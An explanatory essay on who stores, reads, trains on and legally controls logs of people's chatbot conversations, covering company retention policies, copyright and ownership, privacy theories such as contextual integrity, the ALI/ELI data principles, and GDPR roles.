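# Who should control the logs of people's conversations with AI

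## What a conversation log contains and who holds it

A conversation log is the stored record of an exchange between a person and an AI system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Companies keep these logs so that people can resume old conversations, and to catch misuse, investigate failures and train later models. Employers, schools, courts, regulators, researchers and the families of people who came to harm also want access to them. No single party has full control of the logs. What each can do with them depends on contracts, the law and whose computers store them.

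The user is the person who talks to the system. The developer is the company that trains the model and usually runs it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude. Often a deployer, such as an employer, a school or an app maker, offers the system to its own users. When someone opens ChatGPT at home, OpenAI is both developer and deployer. When they ask a bank's help assistant a question, the bank is the deployer, and they may never learn whose model produced the answer.

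### What the record holds

A log consists mainly of the prompts (what the user typed or said), the replies, and any files the user uploaded. Users can normally see all of this in their chat history, and with a personal account they can download it. ChatGPT users get a ZIP archive within about a week, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*.

An exported ChatGPT archive holds more than the chat window shows. In the exports used for *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory feature, messages carry identifiers, creation times and the name of the model, and separate files list the conversations the user shared and the replies the user rated. *ChatGPT Export Format*, the documentation for a tool that converts these archives, also lists an account profile with email address, phone number and birth year. According to the same documentation, a conversation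 branches when the user edits an earlier message, so the original wording can stay in the file.

Along with the conversation, OpenAI collects the user's IP address, device type, general location, times of use, name, date of birth and payment details, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026). A user who connects their phone's address book also uploads details of contacts who have never used the service.

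Other parts of the log are mostly hidden from the user. Deployers usually write a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that sets its role, tone and limits. A strange reply may make sense only when read alongside those instructions. Many systems also use tools to search the web, run code, change files or call another company's service. A complete log records each call and its result, while the user may see only a short notice that something happened. Some of that record ends up elsewhere. OpenAI warns its business customers that data sent to an outside tool server falls under that server's own retention policy.

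Before they answer, many models also generate a long working text, which developers call reasoning or thinking. Users of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models get a summary of it at most. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text. A different model writes the summary, which is off by default on recent Claude models. The app maker receives the full reasoning in encrypted form, so it can store this part of the log but cannot read it. It has to send the encrypted block back unchanged as the conversation continues, and Anthropic's server decrypts it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar scheme, with optional summaries and encrypted reasoning for customers who store nothing on OpenAI's servers.

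The last items in a log are scores from safety classifiers, programs that rate conversations for signs of harmful content or misuse. Companies may keep these scores longer than the conversation itself. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, which covers its consumer products, allows the company to keep chats that its systems flag as violations for up to two years and the scores for up to seven. *ChatGPT Export Format* lists ratings and settings among the exported files but no such scores. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who confide in chatbots, found that companies keep more detailed and longer-lasting access to chat histories than users do.

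### Why a chat reveals more than a search query

People have typed worries into search engines for decades, but the legal scholar Théodore Christakis, who compared the policies of five consumer chatbots, thinks the main difference with chatbots is how deeply people confide in them. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* gives the example of a user who writes that he has had headaches and nausea for three weeks, is terrified that it may be serious, and has not told his wife because she is already worried about her mother's diagnosis. A search engine would have received something like "headache nausea three weeks". The chat log also records his fear, what he is keeping from his wife, and her worry about her mother's diagnosis, in sentences that any reviewer can follow.

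Users seem to know that their chatbot conversations are sensitive, but they share personal information anyway. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. They found that 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a larger share than for email or social media posts. Yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT, and 35% had discussed their personal finances.

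Chat logs can reveal personal traits even after the messages stating them are removed. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected full ChatGPT histories from consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. They then removed messages in which people stated traits such as their age, gender or religion, and had a language model guess the traits of 1,057 users from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5% of a history contained most of the signal for country and gender.

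For 212 of the Indian users, the researchers also had Google and YouTube histories. Religion and income were easier to infer from search queries, while age, education and voting preference were easier to infer from chats. The group was small and included 174 men, so the exact split may not hold elsewhere, but it is evidence that chats don't expose more of everything, though they do show how the facts about a person connect.

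The same experiment shows the risks of de-identified logs, which have had names and other direct identifiers removed. The model could still infer traits of many users from these logs, but it mistook half of the women for men and identified nobody aged 45 or over correctly. De-identified logs can therefore expose some users and lead to false conclusions about others.

### Who has custody

Custody means physically or cryptographically holding the log, which is different from being allowed to read or use it. Who has custody depends mostly on how the user reaches the model. The retention periods below (how long a holder keeps the log before deleting it) are OpenAI's for the first three arrangements. Those for the cloud platform come from AWS's *Data retention*, a guide to Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for using models from several developers.

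| Arrangement | Who has custody | Usual retention period |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | The developer | OpenAI: until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| Employer's account | The developer, with the employer able to export a copy | OpenAI: until the user deletes the chat, unless the employer sets a period of 90 days or more |
| App built on a developer's model | The app maker and the developer, each with its own copy | OpenAI: up to 30 days for its abuse-monitoring copy; the app maker sets its own period |
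| Model reached through a cloud platform | The platform, plus any copy the deployer keeps | AWS: from nothing to 30 days for abuse checks, depending on the model |
| Open-weight model run by the deployer | The deployer | Whatever the deployer chooses |

Every retention period has exceptions. OpenAI keeps deleted consumer chats longer when the law requires it, or when it has banned an account and wants to keep the evidence.

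Users are most likely to misjudge who holds their logs when they talk to an AI through another company's app, because the conversation appears in one place but both the app maker and the AI developer may store it. The developer's copy contains prompts, replies and classifier outputs. Some features of OpenAI's service also store whole conversations until the customer deletes them. Approved customers can instead get zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no prompts or replies after processing a request, with stated exceptions. This doesn't cover the app maker's copy, which may be less secure. Tran and colleagues report that in December 2024 the chatbot provider WotNot exposed more than 340,000 private chat logs through an unprotected cloud system.

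When a model runs on a cloud platform, its developer can set conditions on how conversations are handled without holding the logs. Anthropic requires human review for access to Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but AWS stores the text, reviews it and shares none of it with Anthropic. Customers who have set retention to zero get an error instead of an answer from these models, unless AWS has approved an exemption in coordination with Anthropic. AWS keeps nothing from conversations with Claude Opus 4.8, an older model.

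Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A deployer that runs one on its own machines sends the developer nothing, and no log exists unless the deployer's software writes one. Tran and colleagues note that organisations in medicine, journalism and fact-checking have chosen open models to avoid putting patients' or clients' data at risk. Even on Amazon's cloud, the platform keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days but exempts OpenAI's open-weight models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

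A few companies have tried to build services where nobody keeps the log afterwards. According to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*, Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses a request only to answer it and prevents Apple from accessing the content, and Meta has begun rolling out a similar mode called "Incognito Chat."

### Who wants the logs

Users want to find their old conversations and decide who else sees them. Tran and colleagues gave each respondent 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their chats. Prior consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying details made sharing more acceptable. Whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company made no detectable difference, and neither did the purpose. The researchers suggest that people may object to sharing whoever receives the data, or that the scenarios may have missed the distinctions people care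 about. The result therefore does not establish that users don't mind who has their logs.

People mentioned in other people's chats also have an interest in the logs, but almost no way to act on it. The wife and mother-in-law in Christakis's example have no account, so they cannot view or delete the record, and they probably do not know it exists.

Deployers are responsible for what happens on their systems. An employer wants to check that staff have not pasted trade secrets into a chatbot, and a school wants to know if a pupil is in danger. Developers need the logs to run the service, detect abuse and find faults. They also use the logs commercially. The companies behind the major consumer chatbots train their models on chats by default, and OpenAI personalises advertisements for users on its free and cheapest paid plans.

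Victims and bereaved families usually seek logs after the harm has happened. They want to know what a chatbot told someone who then died, or who attacked them or a relative, but the conversation may be in an account they cannot open. Parents who have linked their account to their teenager's can learn of some dangers earlier, because OpenAI will alert them when it detects a serious safety concern.

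Regulators look for evidence of whether a company followed the rules. Courts need evidence for the disputes before them and can order a company to keep chats that users thought they had deleted.

Researchers mostly depend on donated logs. European data-protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company processes about them, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used this right to collect the chat histories of 300 volunteers. Their conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 in WildChat, a large public collection of chats. Researchers who study only public collections will therefore tend to miss long conversations.

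### Six powers

"Control" over a log covers six separate powers:

- to store it, and to set how long it lasts
- to delete it
- to read it
- to disclose it to someone else
- to monitor it, by running software or human reviewers over it for signs of abuse
- to train on it, which here includes building safety classifiers as well as later models

Different parties can hold different powers over a conversation log. Suppose an employee drafts a complaint about a manager in a ChatGPT Enterprise account. OpenAI stores the chat, while the employer can set the retention period. The employee can read the chat, and under OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, an administrator may also be able to access, export, audit, retain and delete it. Exporting the chat makes it possible to disclose it, but the employee has less power to do so than with a personal account, because OpenAI does not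 offer self-service export in Enterprise workspaces. Both companies may monitor the chat, the employer through audits and OpenAI to enforce its usage policies. OpenAI does not train on the chat by default, but the administrator, rather than the employee, can opt in to sharing it for that purpose.

OpenAI tells users that if an employer claims the email domain they used to open an account, the employer's administrator may gain the same access to the data in that account.

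### A homework tutor

Suppose a school district hires a software vendor to provide a homework tutor, and the vendor builds it on an AI developer's model. One evening a pupil uploads a worksheet on fractions and asks for help with the third question. While working on it, the pupil mentions that a parent has just lost their job.

The vendor's servers hold the conversation, the worksheet, the pupil's account and the hidden instructions that tell the model to coach rather than give answers. The district holds the enrolment list that ties the account to a name, and its staff can see whatever the vendor's teacher dashboard displays. The developer receives the text and the worksheet with each request. Under OpenAI's default terms, it keeps the prompts, the replies and its classifiers' outputs for up to 30 days. Its customer is the vendor, and it doesn't know who the pupil is unless the vendor passes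 that on or the pupil types it. If the developer withholds the model's full reasoning, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, nobody else can read it. The pupil can see the chat on the tutor's screen for as long as the vendor shows it, and the parent who lost the job has no copy of anything.

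## Whether a conversation can be owned

The law doesn't treat most of what is in a log as property, and the parts it does treat as property may belong to different people. In the homework example, the parent might feel that the news about their job belongs to them, but the pupil who typed it, the vendor that built the tutor and the developer whose model wrote the replies could each claim the log too. If one of them owned it, they would have most of the six powers, because an owner can normally keep a thing, destroy it, lend it and exclude everyone else.

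### Facts, wording and the company's copy

Facts generally have no owner. In 1991 the US Supreme Court held that a telephone company had no copyright in the names and numbers in its directory, however much work it had put into collecting them. In 1979 an English court held that a student who got hold of an exam paper in advance had not stolen the information on it, because the law of theft did not count information as property. If someone takes a bicycle, its owner can't ride it, but any number of people can use the same information at once. The law does protect some secrets, such as what a patient tells a doctor, without making them property that an owner could enforce against everyone. It does this mostly by putting duties on the people who learn them.

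Copyright covers the wording of an original text, but not the facts in it. A user who types a page about their divorce probably holds the copyright in that page, while a prompt like "headache nausea three weeks" is too short to qualify. In the United States and Britain, an employer usually owns what staff write as part of their job, including prompts. A worksheet that a pupil uploads still belongs to whoever wrote or published it.

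The AI's replies are harder to claim. US copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 when it refused copyright for a picture that the applicant had credited solely to an AI system. The US Copyright Office concluded the same year that prompts alone generally don't give users enough control to make them authors of the result. Users can have rights in what they add or creatively rearrange, but an ordinary reply, such as an explanation of fractions, probably has no copyright owner in the United States.

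Even where copyright exists, it gives the user little control over the log. An English court settled a similar question about letters in 1741, after the poet Alexander Pope sued a bookseller who had printed his correspondence. The writer of a letter keeps the right to publish the words, but the recipient owns the paper. Pope could stop the printing of letters he had written, but the ruling did not entitle him to get them back from his friends. A chatbot user is in much the same position, because the company holds the log.

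Terms of service use the word "own" in a narrow sense. Under OpenAI's consumer terms, users keep any rights they have in their prompts and own the replies, but only "as between" the user and OpenAI. OpenAI gives up any rights it may have in the replies, so a user can sell a story that ChatGPT wrote without OpenAI claiming rights in it. The terms don't bind anyone else, and they can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise. OpenAI also holds the only full copy of the conversation and keeps a licence to use the content to run and improve its services, subject to the user's settings.

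Developers would also struggle to prove that they own the logs. They own or rent the servers, and they may be able to protect a large collection of chats as a trade secret. The European Union gives database makers a right that protects investment in gathering existing data, but the EU's top court held in 2004 that the cost of creating new data doesn't count. Developers rarely need to prove ownership, because they already have the logs. A New York ruling treated OpenAI's ownership of its logs as uncontested.

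### Paying people for their data

Some reformers want to change the law so that people own their data, or at least get paid for it. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl trace the idea to Lanier's book *Who Owns the Future?* (2013). Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner developed it in *Radical Markets* (2018). In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues argue that when technology companies treat data as free, they neglect users' part in creating it, weaken users' incentives and spread the gains unequally. On this view, someone who corrects a chatbot's mistakes about tax law has done a job and should be paid for it.

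The legal scholar Viljoen argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that paying users for their data would not give them much bargaining power, because one person's data is worth almost nothing without everyone else's. People also tend to underprice their privacy, because the risk grows after the sale as companies combine the data with other sources and find new uses for it. For example, people who tagged their friends in photos in 2009 could not have known that companies working with the police would use those photos for facial recognition ten years later. The pressure to sell would also fall on those who most need the money. Viljoen finds the objection that billions of tiny payments would be unworkable less convincing, since online advertising exchanges already handle transactions on that scale.

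Selling chat logs raises a further problem because they often contain other people's secrets. If the man with the headaches sold his log, the buyer would also learn about his wife's worries and her mother's diagnosis.

Supporters propose to solve the bargaining problem with collective organisations, such as a union for people who produce data. A union could raise the price, but the wife would not be a member, and most users wouldn't necessarily get paid. Lanier's later version of the idea, "data dignity", would trace and pay the most unique and influential contributors to a model. NAB Amplify, a broadcasting trade site, quotes him as saying that it "wouldn't necessarily account for the billions of people who have made ambient contributions", though he hopes that unions and guilds would bring more of them in over time. Payment might still be a fair way to share revenue from training, but it's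 a poor way to decide who may read a conversation.

### Whether the information goes where it should

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that information should move in ways that suit the setting it came from. She thinks it is a mistake to start from either ownership or control. She took the idea of separate settings from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that different areas of life, such as medicine and politics, have their own standards of justice.

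A fuller account comes from Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, where she describes each flow of information by three things:

- the actors, meaning the person the information is about, the sender and the recipient
- the type of information
- the "transmission principle", or the condition on which the information moves

When someone applies for a mortgage, a credit bureau sends their credit report to the bank on condition that the applicant has signed a waiver. Information can also be shared under other conditions, such as confidentiality, legal compulsion or sale. Control by the person the information describes is only one possible condition, so a user's clicking "accept" does not settle whether the flow of their information is appropriate.

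Some new flows of information break old norms but are still worth having. To judge them, Nissenbaum looks at who gains and loses, then at wider values such as fairness and the balance of power, and then at the purposes of the setting. Lax access to medical records embarrasses patients, and it can also lead people to avoid diagnosis, which defeats the purpose of medicine. The same reasoning would count against letting an advertiser see the headache chat. It would be easier to defend letting a reviewer read a chat because the user seems about to attempt suicide.

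It is much less clear what kind of setting a chatbot conversation is. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the legal scholar Diamantis asks how a neutral judge would apply the theory in a dispute between a company and a user. Nissenbaum's supporters compare a search engine to a public library. Google might reply that its users are customers, or the product it offers to advertisers, and the advertisers may have yet another view. The judge would have to weigh values such as freedom, efficiency and security without a ranking of them. Diamantis predicts that companies would win more often over time, because they have more money and can keep bringing modified versions of a practice to court. Their victories would also last longer, because a practice that survives a challenge and becomes common turns into one of the norms judges use to assess later practices.

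Chatbots seem especially exposed to this objection. The pupil's conversation moved from school to family finances in a single message.

Nissenbaum has a partial reply. She refuses to let a company's business model define the setting, because the company could then give itself permission. She would rely on people who know the field, such as teachers and doctors, to work out the norms. That could work for a homework tutor, and a legislature could enact the resulting rules so that judges didn't have to work them out in each case. It is harder to see who the experts would be for a general chatbot that people use as a tutor, doctor and diary. Diamantis doesn't offer a replacement, and he accepts that every rival theory may be worse.

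### Data from one person, used on another

Both Nissenbaum's theory and the proposal to pay users start with the person whose information is shared. Viljoen is more concerned with the other people affected by its use. In her main example, a former gang member called Adam willingly posts photos of his tattoos and labels them as gang-related. A company trains a recognition tool on them, and the police use the tool to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam consented and approves of the result, so stronger rights for him would not help Ben, who had no say.

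Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company vertical, and the relation between Adam and Ben horizontal. She argues that privacy law deals mostly with vertical relations, although companies collect data largely because of what it tells them about people like Ben. Chat logs are well suited to this use. A company could learn patterns from some users, like those Zaman and Garimella's model detected, and apply them to others. Even if a woman deleted every chat about her pregnancy, a company could still infer it from what other pregnant women wrote.

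Viljoen thinks data collection can be legitimate even without everyone's consent. She imagines a town in a drought where the public water authority wants detailed data on every household's use so that it can share out water fairly. If the few residents who object can all opt out, the authority may not have enough good data to plan with, and the poorest and driest districts will suffer most. Opting out would also do little to protect an objector, because the authority can estimate her habits from similar households. Viljoen thinks the authority can legitimately make collection mandatory, provided that the people it affects are properly represented in decisions about its purposes and conditions. A private company collecting the same data for its own ends would not meet that standard, even if every household had signed a consent form.

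If this approach were applied to private conversations, a majority could vote to have a minority's chats read. Compulsory collection would also probably make many people stop confiding in chatbots, whereas people can't stop using water when their use is recorded. Viljoen would keep some individual protections, including a right not to be singled out or re-identified from data meant to show general trends. Her argument also depends on real representation, which chatbot users don't have today. Her theory explains well what consent leaves out, but it leaves open which public should decide about ChatGPT's logs, and that is hard to settle for a service with users in many countries.

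### Rights for everyone who helped produce the data

The *ALI/ELI Principles for a Data Economy* (2023) contains the most detailed scheme for dividing rights without naming an owner. The American Law Institute and the European Law Institute, associations of judges, lawyers and academics that draft model rules for courts and legislatures, adopted the Principles in May and September 2021 respectively. The Principles aren't law, and they give way to data-protection law where the two conflict. They mainly concern large collections of data, so they fit a developer's store of chats better than a single conversation. A German data ethics body had already adopted their approach to jointly produced data in full in 2019, according to the European Law Institute's *Guide to the ALI-ELI Principles for a Data Economy* (2023).

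The Principles use the term "co-generated data" for data that someone other than its controller helped to produce. The controller is whoever can access the data and decide why and how to process it. Four factors determine how large a share each party had in producing the data, in this order of priority:

1. how far the party is the subject of the information, or owns or operates the thing that it describes
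2. how far the data came from the party's own activity, or from the use of a product or service that the party owns or operates
3. how far the party collected or assembled the data in a way that created something of a new quality
4. how far the data came from the use of a computer program, or another part of a product or service, that the party developed

Under the ALI/ELI Principles, an insignificant contribution doesn't count, and even a large one doesn't create a right by itself. The decision-maker weighs the party's share, its reasons for wanting the right, the legitimate interests of the controller and others in refusing it, any imbalance in bargaining power, and the public interest, including fair competition.

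There are four main rights that a party might get:

- **Access, or a copy to take elsewhere.** Good reasons include the normal use of a product, a supplier's quality checks, an urgent need to establish facts, and avoiding lock-in to one company.
- **An end to a particular use, up to deletion.** The use must cause significant harm, or be likely to, and its purpose must clash with the way the party came to contribute.
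- **Correction.** The error must threaten more than trivial harm, and fixing it must not cost too much by comparison.
- **A share of the profits.** Normally there is none without a contract or statute. The exception requires exceptionally high profits, a contributor who could not bargain effectively, and a contribution that was irreplaceable or took significant effort or expense.

### One log and four claims

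Suppose that a tenant asks a housing charity's chatbot how long she has to challenge an eviction. The charity runs the chatbot on a developer's model, and both keep a copy of the conversation. The tenant mentions her rent arrears and writes that her landlord, whom she names, has cut off the heating. The chatbot gives her the wrong deadline. The Principles don't discuss such a case, but their factors would probably divide the rights like this:

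| Party | Share in the log | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Large: much of it is about her, and she typed the prompts | A copy, and an end to harmful unrelated uses, such as sale to a firm that screens tenants |
| Landlord | Large for the lines about him, none for the rest | Correction if the claim is false and could harm him, but no copy of the chat |
| Charity | Moderate: it operates the service | Access to the developer's copy when it needs to check the quality of the advice |
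| Developer | Lower in priority: it built the model | Access to the charity's copy when it needs to trace a fault |

The top factor applies to the landlord even though he typed nothing and has no copyright, but the listed grounds don't fit his case very well. To stop a use, he would have to show that its purpose conflicted with how he contributed, and he never chose to contribute. Correction is also awkward, because the log may accurately record what the tenant wrote even if what she wrote was untrue. Attaching a note with his account would make more sense than rewriting her words.

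The tenant would have a strong claim to a copy if she urgently needed to show the eviction court what the chatbot told her. But the ground that allows access to establish facts applies only if access is unlikely to harm the controller's interests. If she wants to sue the charity or the developer over the wrong deadline, access would probably harm them, so this ground is probably unavailable when an injured user may need it most. The list of grounds isn't exhaustive, so a court could still decide in her favour.

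She probably couldn't stop the developer from training a model on the chat. She could fairly easily argue that training was a different purpose, since she came for housing advice, but it would be much harder to prove that one conversation among millions had caused her significant harm. The charity might do better through its contract. The ALI/ELI Principles recommend default terms for companies that only process data on another's behalf. Under those terms, the company may use the data for its own purposes only as far as reasonably necessary to improve the service, and without harming the customer's legitimate interests. But the developer could argue that training its next model improves the service, and the parties can agree on different terms.

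Diamantis's complaint about open-ended balancing applies to this scheme too. It puts only the factors for each party's share in a fixed order, so the judge still has to weigh that share against everything else. Still, deciding whether a particular tenant should get a particular copy is easier than deciding what kind of setting a chatbot is.

Viljoen's objection is more serious. Suppose the screening firm learns from the tenant's chat and then rejects a stranger who resembles her. He contributed nothing to the log, so he has no claim as a co-producer. In a separate chapter on the public interest, the ALI/ELI Principles support rights for people who contributed nothing, if the intrusion on others is necessary, suitable and proportionate. But the detailed rules in that chapter concern access, whereas the stranger wants the firm to stop using the tenant's chat.

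### When everyone can refuse

Giving rights to more people can leave a resource unused, a problem that the legal scholar Michael Heller called the tragedy of the anticommons in 1998. He had noticed that many shops in Moscow stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the street outside. Several parties held rights over each shop, and no one could open it without the others' consent.

A log could end up like one of those shops. If the tenant, landlord, charity and developer could each veto a proposed use, and each independently agreed nine times out of ten, all four would agree about 66% of the time. If the tenant had named two more people, who also had vetoes and agreed as often, all six would agree about 53% of the time.

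How much refusals matter depends on how the logs are used. Training a model or a safety classifier takes many logs, and no single one is essential. A few refusals therefore do little damage, although they also do little to protect the people who refuse, as in the water example. As more people refuse, the results gradually get worse. Viljoen notes that health authorities wanted 60% of the population to use COVID-19 contact-tracing apps, while others argued that the apps helped at much lower levels of use. The missing logs may also be the ones most needed, since people who use a chatbot to plan fraud would be among the first to opt out of fraud detection.

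An investigator who wants to know why the chatbot gave the wrong deadline needs that particular conversation, and similar ones won't replace it. A single veto over access to it would end the inquiry, and that veto might come from the party with the most to hide.

Emergency access would help with some of these cases. A law could let a named body open a log without anyone's consent when a life is at risk, and forbid that body from using the contents for anything else. The public-interest rules in the ALI/ELI Principles would support such limits, because they restrict what recipients may do with data and allow safeguards such as disclosure only to a trusted third party. Emergency access would not help with slower work, such as building a better classifier or finding out why a chatbot has been giving tenants wrong deadlines for a year. If the law defined emergencies broadly enough to include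 that work, the exception would cover almost everything.

Compulsory licences come from copyright law. In the United States, one lets musicians record a cover of a released song without the songwriter's permission, as long as they pay a fee set under the law. A similar licence could let a safety laboratory train a classifier on chats under fixed conditions, without asking every contributor. It would work best when nobody reads individual conversations and the classifier doesn't reveal them, which would take more than removing names.

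Licence fees suit songwriters, who mostly want to be paid, but many people who confide in a chatbot want nobody else to know what they said. A fee would be little comfort to a tenant whose landlord read her chat. Someone would also have to decide which uses the licence covered. A trustee holding many users' rights could decide for all of them, though the landlord would have no vote. If developers decided, the licence would differ little from the terms of service they write now.

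## What contracts and data-protection law give each party

Terms of service ordinarily determine who can do what with a log. The developer writes them, and the user accepts them, usually without reading them. Data-protection law limits what the terms can allow, much more strictly in Europe than in the United States.

### What consumers accept

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University (2025) compared the terms of six US developers that by some estimates have nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. They gathered 28 documents as they stood in May 2025, including the main privacy policies, the pages linked from them, and the notices shown to people opening a new account. They sorted the contents by hand into categories drawn mostly from the California Consumer Privacy Act, the broadest privacy law in the United States, which all six companies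 must follow when they serve Californians.

All six developers appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic was the last to start, in September 2025, and the researchers updated their findings to include it. The evidence was weakest for Amazon, whose written policies didn't mention AI training. The researchers relied instead on a notice in its Nova chatbot, which warned that Amazon might keep and review conversations to improve its services, "including AI models".

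| Developer | How long it kept chats | Chats of users under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Some indefinitely | No separate rule stated |
| Anthropic | 30 days, or five years if the user allowed training | Accepted no users under 18 |
| Google | 18 months by default, three years for chats that a person had reviewed | Trained on them only if the teenager opted in |
| Meta | Indefinitely, with no clear limit | No separate rule stated |
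| Microsoft | Deleted them periodically | Did not train on them |
| OpenAI | Some indefinitely | No separate rule stated |

King and colleagues concluded that companies that stated no separate rule for teenagers probably trained on teenagers' chats as well. A proposed class action filed in October 2026 accuses OpenAI of doing so without valid consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*.

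The researchers took "may use" to mean "does use" unless a company ruled the practice out. Their study therefore shows what developers reserved the right to do, which could be more than the developers actually did. The researchers also contradict themselves about Google, saying in one place that it offered no clear way to opt out of training and listing one elsewhere.

Their finding about where companies disclose data practices is better supported. In nearly every case, a help page or product notice disclosed a practice that the main privacy policy left out. The team had to read six documents to learn what OpenAI did with chats.

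According to its help page on consumer data, OpenAI may train on prompts, replies, images and files from personal accounts unless the user switches this off. While the user allows training, OpenAI may also de-identify copies of chats and separate them from the account. Deleting a chat doesn't remove these copies. OpenAI doesn't train on "temporary chats", though it may keep them for 30 days for safety purposes.

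The use of conversations for advertising has changed more than their use for training. OpenAI now personalises ads for some users, but under its *Europe privacy policy* (2026) it uses Europeans' past chats for this only with their consent. Those who refuse can choose generic ads or a free version with no ads but tighter limits. OpenAI doesn't ask Europeans for consent to train on their chats, relying on a different legal ground. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would start using people's conversations with its AI to personalise ads in most countries.

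### Anthropic's change of August 2025

According to an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user had opted in or had reported the chat to the company (for example, through the feedback buttons), or if the chat had been flagged for safety review. On August 28, 2025, the company announced that it would train on these chats unless the user opted out.

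Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents whether Anthropic may use their data as a new choice for users of its Free, Pro and Max plans. New users choose when they sign up. Existing users saw a pop-up window and had until October 8 to decide. After that, they had to make a choice before they could continue using Claude. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the same change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may now use the data unless the user disables the setting. Both descriptions are accurate, since Anthropic required all these users to choose, which few companies do, but set the default to yes.

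Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. Users can't choose the retention period separately. Anthropic argues that keeping chats longer helps it develop models and improve safety. The new terms apply only to new chats and to old ones that the user resumes.

If a user switches training off, Anthropic stops using their old and new chats for future training. It also leaves out any chat the user deletes. Neither step affects training in progress or models already trained. Chats in Claude's incognito mode are not used for training, whatever the setting.

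The change kept the exceptions for feedback and flagged chats, which Wheeler notes Anthropic may still process after a user opts out. Someone who has refused training and then clicks the thumbs-down button gives Anthropic permission to keep the data attached to that feedback for five years. The button looks like a way to complain about one reply, and many users probably don't realise that it overrides their setting. OpenAI's Europe policy similarly lists feedback as a route into training separate from the main setting.

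The exception for flagged chats is easier to defend, since people planning abuse would be among the first to opt out. But classifiers make mistakes, and a novelist whose murder scene is flagged loses the benefit of opting out despite doing nothing wrong.

### What business customers get

The default is the opposite for businesses. OpenAI doesn't train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces, or from its API (which app makers use to send requests to a model), unless the customer agrees. Customers can choose to share data from a whole organisation or a single project, according to OpenAI. Anthropic's 2025 change also excluded its work, government and education services and its API.

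King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which paying organisations get privacy automatically and consumers have to ask for it, if they can get it at all. The most likely reason is bargaining power. A bank can refuse to sign a contract that lets the AI company train on its clients' details, while a single consumer can only accept the terms or leave.

Commercial terms have exceptions too. Anthropic keeps organisations' flagged chats and feedback for as long as it keeps those of consumers. It may keep anonymised data longer if the contract permits, and it normally requires 30-day retention for its strongest models.

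These protections apply to the customer, who is often not the person typing. An employee who asks ChatGPT Enterprise about a stomach ulcer has more protection against OpenAI training on the chat than someone with a free account, but less privacy from their manager, because the employer's administrator can read it.

Employment and privacy law limits what a manager may do with this access. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer whose employer had read messages to his fiancée and brother on a work messaging account. The employer had banned personal use, but the Romanian courts had not checked whether it had warned him that it might read the content of his messages, or properly considered whether less intrusive monitoring would have been enough. Employers in Europe therefore need to have a good reason to read staff chats and to warn staff beforehand.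 In the United States, employers can generally read what staff write on company accounts, particularly if a written policy says so.

### Who is responsible under European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, distinguishes controllers, who decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, who handle it on the controllers' instructions. Users who want to see or delete their data have to ask the controller, and the processor must help the controller respond.

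For personal ChatGPT accounts, the controller is OpenAI's Irish company if the user lives in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, and its San Francisco company if the user lives anywhere else, including Britain. When a business offers a chatbot built on OpenAI's model, OpenAI's contract with the business governs the conversations instead of OpenAI's privacy policy. The business is then typically the controller and OpenAI the processor. A tenant who asked a housing charity's chatbot about her eviction would therefore have to send any request about her data to the charity, even though the model's developer also has a copy.

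Under the GDPR, a company can be both a processor and a controller, because a processor that decides for itself what to use the data for becomes the controller for that use. If the developer trained its next model on the tenant's chat for its own benefit, it would need its own legal justification and would have to answer her directly. Misuse monitoring is harder to classify. The developer writes the rules it enforces, as a controller would, but the contract may describe the monitoring as part of the service the charity has bought.

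In July 2024 Hamburg's data-protection regulator proposed putting more of the responsibility on deployers. It argued that a language model doesn't itself store personal data, so people's requests can concern only the system around the model. It concluded that the deployer should answer these requests, at least when they are about prompts and replies. The Danish regulator had taken a similar view of models in 2023.

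The lawyers Moerel and Storm, in *Data subjects as controllers*, object that this could leave nobody responsible when a developer offers a chatbot straight to the public. If the deployer is whoever uses the model, that might be the person chatting with it. The GDPR exempts individuals who handle data for purely personal or household reasons, so that person wouldn't have to answer anyone's requests, and on Hamburg's reasoning the developer wouldn't either.

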